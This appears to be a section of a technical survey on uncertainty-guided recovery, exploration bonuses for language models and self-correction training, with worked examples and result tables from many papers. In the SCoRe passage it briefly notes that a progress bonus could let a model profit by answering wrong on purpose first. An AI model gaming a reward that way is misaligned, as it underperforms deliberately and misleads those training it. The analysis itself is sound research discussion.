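Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that exploration needs safeguards in settings where a wrong action can be disastrous. They suggest using a second ensemble to estimate how much worse each action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and ruling out actions that the ensemble's members agree are bad. They did not test this. It would work only if the members recognised the danger, and networks trained on the same harmless levels could all miss it.

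## Can uncertainty lead an agent back to familiar states?

If a wrong move could wreck a robot, the robot may do better to return to a familiar situation than to experiment. The uncertainty estimate that led it to explore during training can also guide it back, if its designers penalize uncertainty instead of rewarding it.

### One signal, two signs

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the same uncertainty measure as both a bonus and a penalty. Their agents learn a value function and a model that predicts the next state and reward, which gives them several ways to estimate a state's value. An agent can use the value function directly, or it can simulate one or more steps with the model and combine the predicted rewards with the value of the state it expects to reach. These estimates agree if the model and value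 function are both accurate, so their standard deviation $\sigma$ indicates epistemic uncertainty without the need to train an ensemble.

The agent then ranks its options by

$$\mu+\beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the estimates. Suppose the estimates for one option are 5, 5 and 5, and those for another are 2, 5 and 8. Both average 5, but the standard deviations are 0 and about 2.4. With $\beta=1$ the second option scores 7.4 and the agent tries it. With $\beta=-1$ it scores 2.6 and the agent stays with the first.

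Filos and colleagues tested this in a five-by-five grid. They trained agents on 500 random moves, leaving out every move into or out of one corner cell. Agents that sought inconsistency were more likely to reach the missing cell than agents that moved at random. To test agents that avoided inconsistency, the researchers made the grid noisier, raising the share of moves it replaced with random ones from 10% to 50%. These agents still tended to stay out of the missing cell.

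The paper describes this as robustness to distribution shift, but the grid contains no rewards, so robustness here only means staying out of one cell. The evidence for seeking uncertainty is stronger. In a simulated walking task where the agent got no reward for poor steps, adding $\sigma$ to the agent's planning raised its score from 690 to 1,000, the maximum. With a stricter reward, the score rose from 210 to 330, though each figure is an average of only three runs.

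A penalty on uncertainty can stop an agent from leaving the states covered by its training data, but if the agent is already far from them, all its actions may be about equally uncertain. It has to learn which sequence of actions leads back.

### Retraining a fallen robot

*SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023), short for self-supervised recovery from out-of-distribution situations, rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty. The paper gives the example of a walking robot that collides with a person and ends up on its back for the first time.

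SeRO first estimates how far a state is from the training data. It runs part of the policy network several times with dropout and measures how much each of the network's features varies. It then divides each variance by the largest one recorded for that feature during training, which gives numbers $u_i$ between 0 and 1. The *uncertainty distance* is their weighted average,

$$d=\sum_i w_i u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

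The most uncertain features get the largest weights. If one feature has a value of 0.9 and three others have 0.1 each, the plain average is 0.3 but the uncertainty distance is 0.7, so the unusual feature still has a large effect despite the three ordinary ones.

A frozen copy of the original policy computes this distance so that the recovery signal does not fade as a state becomes familiar. An exploration bonus should fade this way, but if the recovery signal did, a robot that spent long enough on its back would lose its incentive to get up.

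During retraining, the reward depends on where the agent is:

$$r_t=\begin{cases} r_t^{\text{task}} & \text{in a familiar state}\\ -\lambda\, d_{t+1} & \text{in an unfamiliar state}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_{t+1}$ is the uncertainty distance of the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the recovery reward. The agent maximises its total reward over time, so it can accept a brief rise in uncertainty if that helps it return to familiar states sooner.

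Learning to get up could make the robot forget how to walk. To prevent this, SeRO adds a penalty for departing from the original policy,

$$(1-d)\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

When the robot is upright and $d$ is 0.1, the penalty has a weight of 0.9 and keeps the policy close to its old behaviour. When the robot is on its back and $d$ is 0.9, the weight is 0.1, so the policy is free to change. LEEP uses the same measure of difference, $D_{KL}$, but with a constant weight.

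Kim and colleagues used four simulated robots. In the original training, an episode ended as soon as the robot fell or flipped over, so it never experienced what came next. The researchers then started each robot on the ground or upside down. SeRO extends a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). Before any retraining, agents trained with SAC earned the following average returns.

| Robot | Normal start | Fallen or upside-down start |
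|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 11,896 | −635 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,411 | 758 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 4,070 | 576 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,555 | 1 |

After retraining with SeRO, all four robots learned to right themselves and regained roughly their original returns. The HalfCheetah shook its legs to build momentum and tumbled over, sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards. Nobody had designed a reward for these particular movements.

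Retraining with the ordinary task reward failed for all four robots. The ant, for example, learned to move while still upside down, because it could earn some reward that way. Kim and colleagues also tried giving no reward at all in unfamiliar states. The agent then had to reach a familiar state by chance before it could learn anything, and the HalfCheetah never did. The robots that did learn to get up this way didn't regain their original performance.

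In these comparisons, the researchers used their knowledge of the training environment to decide which states counted as familiar. A second version of SeRO instead classified a state as familiar when $d$ was below a threshold, and it performed about as well.

SeRO doesn't enable a robot to get up the first time it falls, because the robot has to train again in the new states, trying movements until some work. That may be practical for a light robot on a soft floor, but not for a car in a ditch. If the retraining takes place in a simulator, someone has to know about the fall to reproduce it. In that case, the designers could have included falls in the original training by letting episodes continue after the robot fell. Kim and colleagues consider only states from which the robot can physically recover.

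### Why pessimism does not bring an agent back

An offline agent can't practise in new states as SeRO does, so most offline methods rely on pessimism about unfamiliar actions.

Offline agents need pessimism because the Bellman update uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. Suppose three of those actions never appear in the data, and each has a true value of 4. If the network's estimates for them are 2, 4 and 7, the update uses 7. An online agent would try the action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't, and the error spreads to earlier states. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method, therefore lowers the estimated values of actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

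Pessimism makes the agent less likely to leave the states in the dataset, but a gust of wind or a slippery floor can still take it outside them. Because the updates only involve states in the dataset, the agent learns that leaving is bad but not how to return. Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of methods that only suppress unfamiliar actions.

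Pessimism also makes it harder to collect better data later. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, point out that a pessimistic agent hardly explores once deployed, so its new data looks much like the old.

### Learning to steer back from fixed data

OOD state correction teaches the missing skill without any new experience. The method of Mao and colleagues, called SCAS, works as follows:

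1. Train a model $M$ on the dataset to predict the next state from a state and an action.
2. Take a recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$, and add random noise to $s$ to get a nearby state $\hat s$.
3. Let the policy choose an action in $\hat s$, and use the model to predict where that action leads.
4. Adjust the policy to bring the predicted state closer to $s'$.

For example, a dataset might show a car driving along the middle of its lane. The method starts a simulated car 30 centimetres too far to the right. If the policy steers straight ahead, the model predicts that the car will still be 30 centimetres off, and the policy gets a penalty. If it steers back to the middle, the penalty disappears. The policy learns a correction that may not appear in the recordings.

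Datasets also contain bad states, and it would be a mistake to steer towards those. SCAS therefore weights each example by how much the recorded step improved the agent's situation:

$$\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{e^{\alpha V(s)}}\;\big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of a state. With $\alpha=1$, a step that raised the value by 1 counts about seven times as much as a step that lowered it by 1. With $\alpha=0$ all familiar states count equally, and Mao and colleagues found that this gave clearly worse results.

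SCAS also discourages unfamiliar actions without a separate term for this, because in a state from the dataset, the actions that lead to the recorded next states are mostly the recorded ones. Mao and colleagues prove that, without the noise, the policy that best satisfies the existing term takes only actions from the data. In their experiments, the agent's value estimates stayed close to the true values, while those of ordinary Q-learning grew out of control.

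On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, a score of 0 corresponds roughly to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour. SCAS averaged 67.5 over 12 datasets of simulated robots, compared with 59.1 for CQL. On six maze tasks it averaged 68.5, compared with 36.3 for CQL and 65.4 for IQL, which never evaluates unfamiliar actions. Much of the advantage on the robots came from the one-legged hopper. On one HalfCheetah dataset, SCAS scored slightly lower than CQL, at 46.6 compared with 47.0.

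These benchmarks don't deliberately push the agent off course, so Mao and colleagues also tested the methods with random noise added to the agent's actions for part of each episode. SCAS scored higher than the other methods at every level of disturbance, and its scores fell less as the disturbance grew.

### Aiming for dense regions

SCAS steers towards particular recorded states. The 2026 method of Ke Jiang and colleagues, DASP (density-aware safety perception), steers towards any region where the dataset has many examples. (Ke Jiang is not one of the Jiangs behind EDE and prioritised level replay.) DASP also starts from a noisy state $\hat s$, but rewards the policy for

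$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log d(\hat s')]$$

where $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state and $d$ is the density of the data there. One network both predicts the next state and estimates its density. The method caps the reward above a chosen density, so the agent only has to reach a reasonably well supported state and not the most common one.

DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 D4RL robot datasets, compared with 76.3 for SCAS and 67.4 for CQL. In the maze tasks, DASP and SCAS scored about the same, at 68.6 and 68.5. The robot comparison isn't quite even, because DASP used a different weight for one robot, while SCAS used the same settings everywhere.

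Another test is closer to recovery, because outside forces pushed the simulated robots into states absent from the data. The table gives the scores with no push and with the strongest push. RORL combines pessimism with smoothing, which makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in the state. OSR-10 is an earlier state-correction method.

| Robot | RORL | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.8 → 35.4 | 67.1 → 50.8 | 70.4 → 54.6 |
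| Hopper | 104.8 → 82.1 | 105.5 → 94.7 | 108.6 → 89.5 |
| Walker2D | 102.4 → 71.8 | 102.0 → 88.6 | 108.6 → 89.1 |

RORL lost between 22% and 47% of its score, and OSR-10 lost between 10% and 24%. Their scores without a push were nearly the same, so this is fairly good evidence that practising corrections helps when the agent is pushed off course. DASP lost 18% to 22%, more than OSR-10 on two of the three robots, though the paper reports slightly smaller losses for DASP than its scores imply. Steering towards density therefore seems to improve general performance more than recovery.

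All these methods learn their corrections inside a model trained on the same limited data. Ke Jiang and colleagues criticise SCAS for depending on an accurate model, but DASP also predicts the next state with a network trained on the dataset. These predictions are probably accurate near the data and less accurate further away. The noise is also small, so the agent practises recovering from a slight stumble, not from lying upside down. SeRO can handle the upside-down robot, but only because it gets new experience in that position.

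### Handing over to a recovery policy

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide when to recover, and leave the recovery to a separate policy. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) does this to protect real robots while they learn. When uncertainty is high, it switches control to a policy that backs away. ExpGen, by contrast, switches to an explorer when its policies disagree.

Before the robot carries out an action, a network estimates the risk that the action will lead to a safety violation, such as pressing too hard on a part, and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. If either exceeds its threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Control returns to the learning policy once its proposed actions pass both checks.

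The recovery policy learns from recordings of people steering the robot away from near-failures. Its reward is the negative of the predicted risk, so training favors actions that lead to safer states, familiar or not. Shithil and Liu train it in advance because a robot that learned to recover by trial and error would experiment in the most dangerous places.

SEVI was tested on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without hitting the surrounding circuit board. The robot trained with each method for three sessions of three hours. The table compares SEVI with a version that reacts only to predicted risk. Both versions use the same recovery policy, so any difference comes from using the uncertainty estimate.

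| Task | Success, risk only | Success, risk and uncertainty | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 77% | 81% | 234 | 154 |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 63% | 67% | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB connector (real) | 66% | 83% | 32 | 15 |

In these tasks, the policy learned faster when the method blocked uncertain actions, even though an exploration bonus would encourage those actions. The final policies also succeeded more often. The learning policy starts with 50 successful demonstrations, so it may not need to explore widely, and a robot that avoids jamming the connector can spend more of its time on useful attempts.

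The safety network still misses many failures in unfamiliar conditions. With new objects on the table and different cable layouts, it flagged 57% of the unsafe USB attempts, down from 82% in familiar conditions. It passed 91% of the safe ones. Shithil and Liu accept that SEVI can't guarantee safety, because both the network and the recovery policy are trained on limited data.

### Correcting a policy where it is unsure

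A milder response is to keep the existing policy in charge and adjust its actions. In residual reinforcement learning, a base policy proposes an action and a smaller learned policy adds a correction. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the correction only where the base policy is uncertain:

$$a=\begin{cases} a_{\text{base}} & \text{if uncertainty} < \tau\\ a_{\text{base}}+a_{\text{correction}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

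The measure of uncertainty is either the distance to the nearest state in the training data or the disagreement within an ensemble of base policies. The correcting policy can then concentrate its trial and error on states where the base policy is likely to need correction. The uncertainty threshold $\tau$ shrinks towards zero during training, so the corrections eventually apply in every state.

With one type of base policy, this method did better than all the alternatives in three simulated tasks where a robot arm lifted or placed objects. Without the uncertainty test, the corrections improved on the base policy in only one of the three tasks. Dodeja and colleagues also moved the policies for one task, putting a can in a bin, from the simulator to a real robot. In ten trials each, the corrected policies did nearly as well as they had in simulation, while the base policies did poorly.

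*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes a way to correct an agent's actions without further training. The agent already has a policy, a value function and an ensemble of models of its environment. At each step, it uses the models to predict the results of different actions. To prepare for states worse than it predicted, it shifts each predicted state slightly in the direction that most lowers that state's value, then picks actions that still lead to good outcomes.

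Planning like this can take the agent into situations its models have no data on, where a plan may look good only because the models are wrong. The method therefore stops simulating further steps as soon as the models' predictions differ too much. Uncertainty here limits how far ahead the agent relies on its predictions, but doesn't steer it toward any particular state.

Herremans and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with altered damping and gearing, and on a hopper with a different body weight or less friction. In every case, performance fell less than it did with the original policy. In a test on the arm, planning without the method's limit made the agent perform worse than not planning at all. On the hopper, larger imagined disturbances improved robustness at first, but performance dropped when they became too large.

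### Exploring along the edge

An agent could also stay near the border between familiar and unfamiliar states, where it can learn something new and still return to familiar ones. Roknilamouki and colleagues want a deployed agent to do this while its policy stays fixed. The agent gathers data along the border while doing its job, and learns from that data only in a later round of training.

A simple approach is to reward the agent for keeping its uncertainty close to a moderate level, $U_{\text{mid}}$. But the agent then goes to one point on the border and stays there, which the paper calls parking. An ordinary exploration bonus avoids this by fading with each visit, but a fixed policy has no bonus to update. Rewarding the agent for climbing towards higher uncertainty doesn't keep it moving either, because its uncertainty stays the same as it walks along the border and it earns no reward.

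Their solution rewards each step $\Delta s$ by

$$\tanh(U_{\text{mid}}-U)\,\langle\nabla U,\Delta s\rangle+\big(1-\tanh|U-U_{\text{mid}}|\big)\,\langle W\nabla U,\Delta s\rangle$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty at the agent's position and $\nabla U$ points in the direction in which it rises fastest. On a flat map, $W$ turns that direction by 90 degrees, so that it points along the border. The angle brackets measure how far the step goes in the given direction. Suppose $U_{\text{mid}}$ is 1. The weights on the two terms are then:

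| Uncertainty at the agent's position | Weight on moving towards higher uncertainty | Weight on moving along the border |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

The sign of the uncertainty term therefore depends on where the agent is, not on whether it is in training or in use. The agent seeks uncertainty while it is in familiar states and avoids it once it has left them.

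In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent circled the uncertain regions and rarely went deep into them. When the researchers also gave it a goal and a time limit, it circled for most of the episode and then headed for the goal. With the simpler reward, it went almost straight to the goal and collected little data.

Roknilamouki and colleagues acknowledge that this was only a demonstration of the idea. They wrote the uncertainty map by hand, so the agent never had to cope with a wrong estimate. In more than two dimensions there are many ways to move along a border, and the agent might repeat a single loop and miss the rest of the border. The method also assumes that the agent can still recover at moderate uncertainty. That assumption would fail at a cliff edge, where the last safe step may look much like the one before it.

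### Familiar but wrong

A state can be familiar because the agent does well there, or because it has failed there many times. The difference matters, as Mao and colleagues' results with $\alpha=0$ show, because when the data includes a lot of poor behaviour, returning to familiar states without regard to value brings the agent back to poor ones.

Dodeja and colleagues encountered a similar problem. Their method assumes that a base policy is right when it is confident. In two kitchen tasks, the training data included people moving objects around aimlessly. States near this data counted as familiar, although the base policy had not necessarily learned anything useful there. The method failed to improve on the base policy when it measured uncertainty by distance to the training data, but worked better when it used ensemble disagreement.

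Staying in familiar states can also prevent improvement. When Dodeja and colleagues stopped lowering the threshold at a minimum value, the robot gradually went back to using the base policy's actions more often, and its final success rate was lower than when the threshold fell to zero.

Using uncertainty for exploration can interfere with using it for recovery. In SeRO's experiments, training episodes ended whenever a robot fell, so the familiar states were all more or less upright, and returning to them meant standing up. An agent trained with an exploration bonus in a simulator would probably have spent a lot of time on the floor. Lying there would then be familiar, and reducing uncertainty would no longer make the robot get up. This matters less if the agent has also learned to stand up, but exploration makes a state familiar even if the agent never finds a way out of it.

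SEVI avoids this problem by estimating risk separately from uncertainty. A dangerous state that the robot knows well has low uncertainty but high risk, so the recovery policy still takes over. Across the three tasks, using both signals led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone.

The way back can be dangerous too. A car that has drifted onto the hard shoulder could return to its lane with one quick turn, but there may be a lorry in that lane. SCAS and DASP score a correction by the state it leads to one step later, so they can favour the quick turn even when a slower return would be safer. Early in training, SEVI's recovery policy sometimes moved the robot to safety, but the learning policy then proposed another unacceptable action. Control switched back and forth between the two policies until the learning policy improved.

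## Do exploration bonuses make language models more robust?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. For a maths question, a program usually checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a multi-step task, such as finding an object in a simulated house, the model writes commands, and the state also includes the environment's responses to them.

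Exact visit counts are almost useless for language models, as they are for a robot's camera images. Each state includes all the preceding tokens, and with just ten plausible tokens at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-token openings. Many of these differ only in wording, so anyone designing an exploration bonus has to decide which differences matter.

Many of these methods build on an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, which is the main reason to encourage exploration.

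### Counting final answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count only final answers. Even over many attempts, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a maths question on average, so a table of counts is practical. The bonus for giving answer $a$ to question $x$ is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is how often the model has given that answer during training. This resembles the count-based bonus from the grid, except that all lines of reasoning with the same final answer share one count.

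The bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it made the models repeat wrong answers too often. Retrying an option can be useful when its reward varies, as with a slot machine, but a wrong answer to a maths question will always be wrong. They therefore tried subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. Another variant disregards earlier answers and penalises those that appear more than once in the current group.

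The table shows results at the end of training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, which trained on one collection of maths problems and were tested on other competition problems. The columns for 32 attempts give the chance that at least one is right.

| Training method | Llama, 1 attempt | Llama, 32 attempts | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
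| Count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

Subtracting a constant improved accuracy on a single attempt the most, while penalising repeats increased the variety of answers the most. These results are averages of three runs, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

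Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 attempts. Both improved methods solved more of these questions than training without a bonus, but training on the questions didn't meaningfully improve any method's test results.

### Measuring novelty inside the model

Final answers are a poor guide to novelty when a task has no short answer to compare. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's hidden states instead, which are the numbers that represent the text inside the network. Their method works as follows:

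1. Sample a group of $k$ answers to a question.
2. Average the last layer's hidden states over each answer's tokens, and compress the result into a vector $h_i$.
3. Add up the vectors' outer products to get $\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i h_ih_i^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant.
4. Add $\beta\,h_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_i$ to the reward for answer $i$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus.

This is nearly the same as the inverse count that O'Donoghue and colleagues derived from linear regression. Suppose eight answers have vectors of length 1, seven of the vectors are identical, the eighth is at right angles to them, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Each of the seven answers gets a bonus of 1/8, and the eighth gets 1/2.

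After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did better than the untrained model with a few attempts per question but worse with many. The bonus removed that disadvantage. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 attempts with the bonus did as well as 256 without it.

The measure depends on the quality of the model's features. When Tuyls and colleagues used it without training, to pick varied answers from a large pool, strong models almost always benefited but some weak ones did worse. It also failed when they made the sampling very random, probably because incoherent answers look novel, much as random noise does in the noisy-TV problem.

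During training, the method compares an answer only with others in the same group. It therefore rewards variety rather than epistemic uncertainty, since an answer the model has given thousands of times can still earn a large bonus if the rest of the group is different. *Count Counts* (2025) instead uses a coin-flipping network to estimate visit counts from hidden states. Each time a state appears, the network trains to predict a new set of random coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1. After $n$ visits to the same state, its best prediction is the average of $n$ tosses, whose expected square is $1/n$. The square root gives a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, as *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains.

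### Variety and robustness

Success over many attempts mainly shows that a right answer is somewhere among them, which is most useful when a checker can pick it out. Researchers sometimes describe it as generalisation, though. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, cite it as evidence that their exploratory training improves generalisation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) achieves the same benefit without a bonus by giving more weight to hard questions, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's success rate. A question that the model solves 1% of the time can count up to 50 times as much as one that it solves half of the time.

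Few studies test whether exploration bonuses help language models on tasks unlike their training tasks. Song et al. and Tuyls et al. trained and tested their models on maths, so the gains they report in accuracy and variety are on familiar kinds of problem.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, trained models on maths with a bonus from random network distillation, then tested them on a wider range of skills: general knowledge, logic puzzles and following instructions. The bonus made the answers more varied, but it slightly lowered maths accuracy and left the model worse at the other tasks than before training. This is probably because the reward depends only on maths, so damage to the model's other abilities doesn't lower the reward and training doesn't correct it.

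The proposed remedy is to train a separate explorer with the bonus, keep its correct and well-formed solutions, and use up to 500 of them per round to teach a student model. The student then trains for correctness alone. In maths, it did better than a model trained for four times as many steps without a bonus, and it avoided the damage to other abilities. This makes exploration safer for the final model, but keeping old abilities doesn't show that the model copes better with new tasks.

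Multi-step tasks offer more to explore, and the results so far are mixed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a small bonus that rewarded a document-searching agent for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent trained without the bonus gained more new abilities, but the comparison is uneven because a hardware problem stopped the bonus run after eight of its ten rounds.

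Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, had more success with a different reward. For each simulated environment, they listed places, objects and possible interactions, and rewarded the agent for the share it discovered. They alternated this with ordinary task training. In use, the agent first explores without a task, writes a summary of what it found, and consults the summary while doing the task it is given. This improved performance, including in a harder version of a household environment. The result supports exploring when lost, but the reward measures coverage of a prepared list, not the agent's uncertainty.

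### Rewarding rare but confident answers

A model can also train on test questions without being given the right answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, it answers each question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces it.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give some reward to less common answers. Their method, DARE, bases the main reward on how often an answer appears and how confident the model was in reaching it. It then adds a bonus proportional to

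$$b(y)=\left(1-\frac{n(y)}{M}\right)\bigl(1-u(y)\bigr)$$

where $n(y)$ is how many of the $M$ attempts gave answer $y$. The uncertainty $u(y)$ is the average entropy of the model's token predictions in those attempts, which is low when the model strongly favours one token at each step.

Suppose that three of the answers in 16 attempts are as follows.

| Answer | Times given | Uncertainty | DARE bonus | Count bonus $1/\sqrt n$ |
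|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

A count bonus favours C, the rarest answer, while DARE favours B, which is less common than A but equally confident. With a checker, trying C would show whether it was right. Without one, the model might train on noise and nothing would reveal the error, much as an offline agent can't test an unfamiliar action. DARE's bonus therefore favours low uncertainty, the opposite of most exploration bonuses, but it can reward wrong answers when the model is confident in them.

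Du and colleagues trained models on one benchmark and tested them on others. DARE did better than majority voting in nearly all of these tests, typically by 2 to 5 percentage points. In some tests the two benchmarks were similar, such as two sets of competition maths problems.

The bonus may account for little of the improvement. On AIME 2024, adding only the bonus to DARE's main reward raised one model's accuracy from 16.6% to 17.2% and lowered another's from 24.7% to 24.3%. When the method also discarded very rare answers, the bonus added between 0.7 and 2.3 points on AIME and a second benchmark. These tests evaluated each model on the benchmark it had trained on, so they don't show how much the bonus contributed under distribution shift.

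### Learning to correct its own answers

Another approach is to have the model practise recovery directly. The model answers a question, is told to look for a possible mistake, and answers again. The instruction doesn't reveal whether the first answer was wrong.

In 2024, language models often made their answers worse when they revised them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of maths problems right at first but only 41.4% after revision. Revision changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

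Training the model to imitate recorded corrections helped only a little. The model got better at fixing the recorded mistakes but worse at fixing its own, which had changed during training. DAgger addresses the same kind of mismatch in imitation learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the model on its current mistakes, but the model learned to give the best first answer it could and then barely change it.

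Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model has mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two answers. This rewards progress, not uncertainty. If $\alpha$ is 2, correcting a mistake earns a total of 3, while being right both times earns 2. A model could therefore gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, but this doesn't seem to have happened. First-attempt accuracy in maths rose to 60.0%, and revision raised it to 64.4%.

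Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. They also tested how well it repaired another model's faulty programs.

| Training | Repairing another model's errors | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Imitating corrections | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

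Imitation taught the model to repair another model's errors almost as well as SCoRe did, but it led the model to make its own programs worse when it revised them. SCoRe's improvement carried over to a new benchmark, although both benchmarks consist of short programming problems.

Imitation can fail even when the recorded errors cover nearly all of the model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted errors in worked multiplication problems and trained small models to flag and correct each one. For the Gemma model, a sample of planted errors included 99% of the errors made by a version trained only on correct solutions. Yet the model trained on planted errors detected 83% of them and only 20% of its own.

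Wu and colleagues think the difference lies in the context. They planted errors at random places, whereas a model tends to make its own errors where the wrong step is plausible in context. The result suggests that training data shouldn't be judged by its support alone, because the same wrong step can be easier to notice in one solution than in another.

Later methods also use the model's own mistakes. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) builds practice examples by pairing wrong and right answers that the model gave to the same question. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, takes new first attempts from the current model throughout training. The remaining errors get harder to fix as the model improves.

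There is some evidence that self-correction transfers to unfamiliar problems. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to find and correct individual wrong steps, then tests them on competition maths and undergraduate course problems from outside the training distribution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct improved by 10.9% on the competition maths and 8.8% on the course problems. On more familiar maths problems, the method scored higher than earlier self-correction methods with fewer corrections, so frequent revision is not a sign of success.

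The benefit of practicing correction also depends on the model's underlying ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained models that reasoned poorly in Korean and then gave them incorrect solutions to revise in Korean. Reinforcement learning didn't teach them to correct the mistakes or make them much better at reasoning in the language.

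## Which failures would remain after thorough exploration?

Suppose an agent estimates its uncertainty well and has visited every state it could reach in training often enough to learn accurate values there. These assumptions rule out the noisy-TV problem, overconfident ensembles and the value errors that exploration can cause. Weltevrede and colleagues' argument implies that the agent then acts optimally in every state it could have reached in training. It can still fail after deployment, often without any rise in its uncertainty.

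### Familiar readings that mean something new

A warehouse robot learns to brake when its distance sensor, which reports metres, reads 4. After a repair, the new sensor reports feet, so the robot starts braking 1.2 metres from the wall instead of 4. The robot has seen these readings thousands of times, so its visit counts are high and the models in its ensemble make similar predictions. More exploration with the old sensor would only have made it more confident.

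A new opponent can cause the same problem. Suppose a goalkeeper saves every shot when it dives to the correct side, and its training opponent shoots left 70% of the time. The goalkeeper has tried both dives thousands of times and correctly values them at 0.7 and 0.3, so it always dives left. An opponent that always shoots right would score every time. Choosing a side at random with equal probability would save half the shots on average against any opponent, but it would save fewer in training.

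The robot could have used a sequence of readings to detect that its sensor had changed. When it moves at one metre per second, the reading should fall by 1 each second, but it now falls by 3.3. Some alternatives to exploration use this kind of clue.

### Varying the conditions, or inferring them

Domain randomisation trains an agent in many versions of a simulator, with friction, weights or lighting drawn at random. The agent isn't told which version it is in, so it learns behaviour that works well on average. Biedenkapp notes that such behaviour is often suboptimal in any single environment. Worst-case training, which prepares the agent for the most harmful conditions, lowers average performance further because it makes the agent very cautious. A policy that infers the current conditions from recent experience can avoid much of this loss.

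The icy-road example used earlier to explain resampling shows the trade-off. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a dry road and −4 on ice, while driving slowly always earns 0.3. Suppose the driver can also test the brakes at the start of a trip, which reduces the reward by 0.1.

| Training method | Resulting behaviour | Average reward, ice on 10% of trips | Average reward, ice on 50% of trips | Reward on an icy trip |
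|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, with ice on 10% of training trips | Always fast | 0.5 | −1.5 | −4 |
| Worst-case training | Always slow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Inferring the surface | Test the brakes, then choose | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

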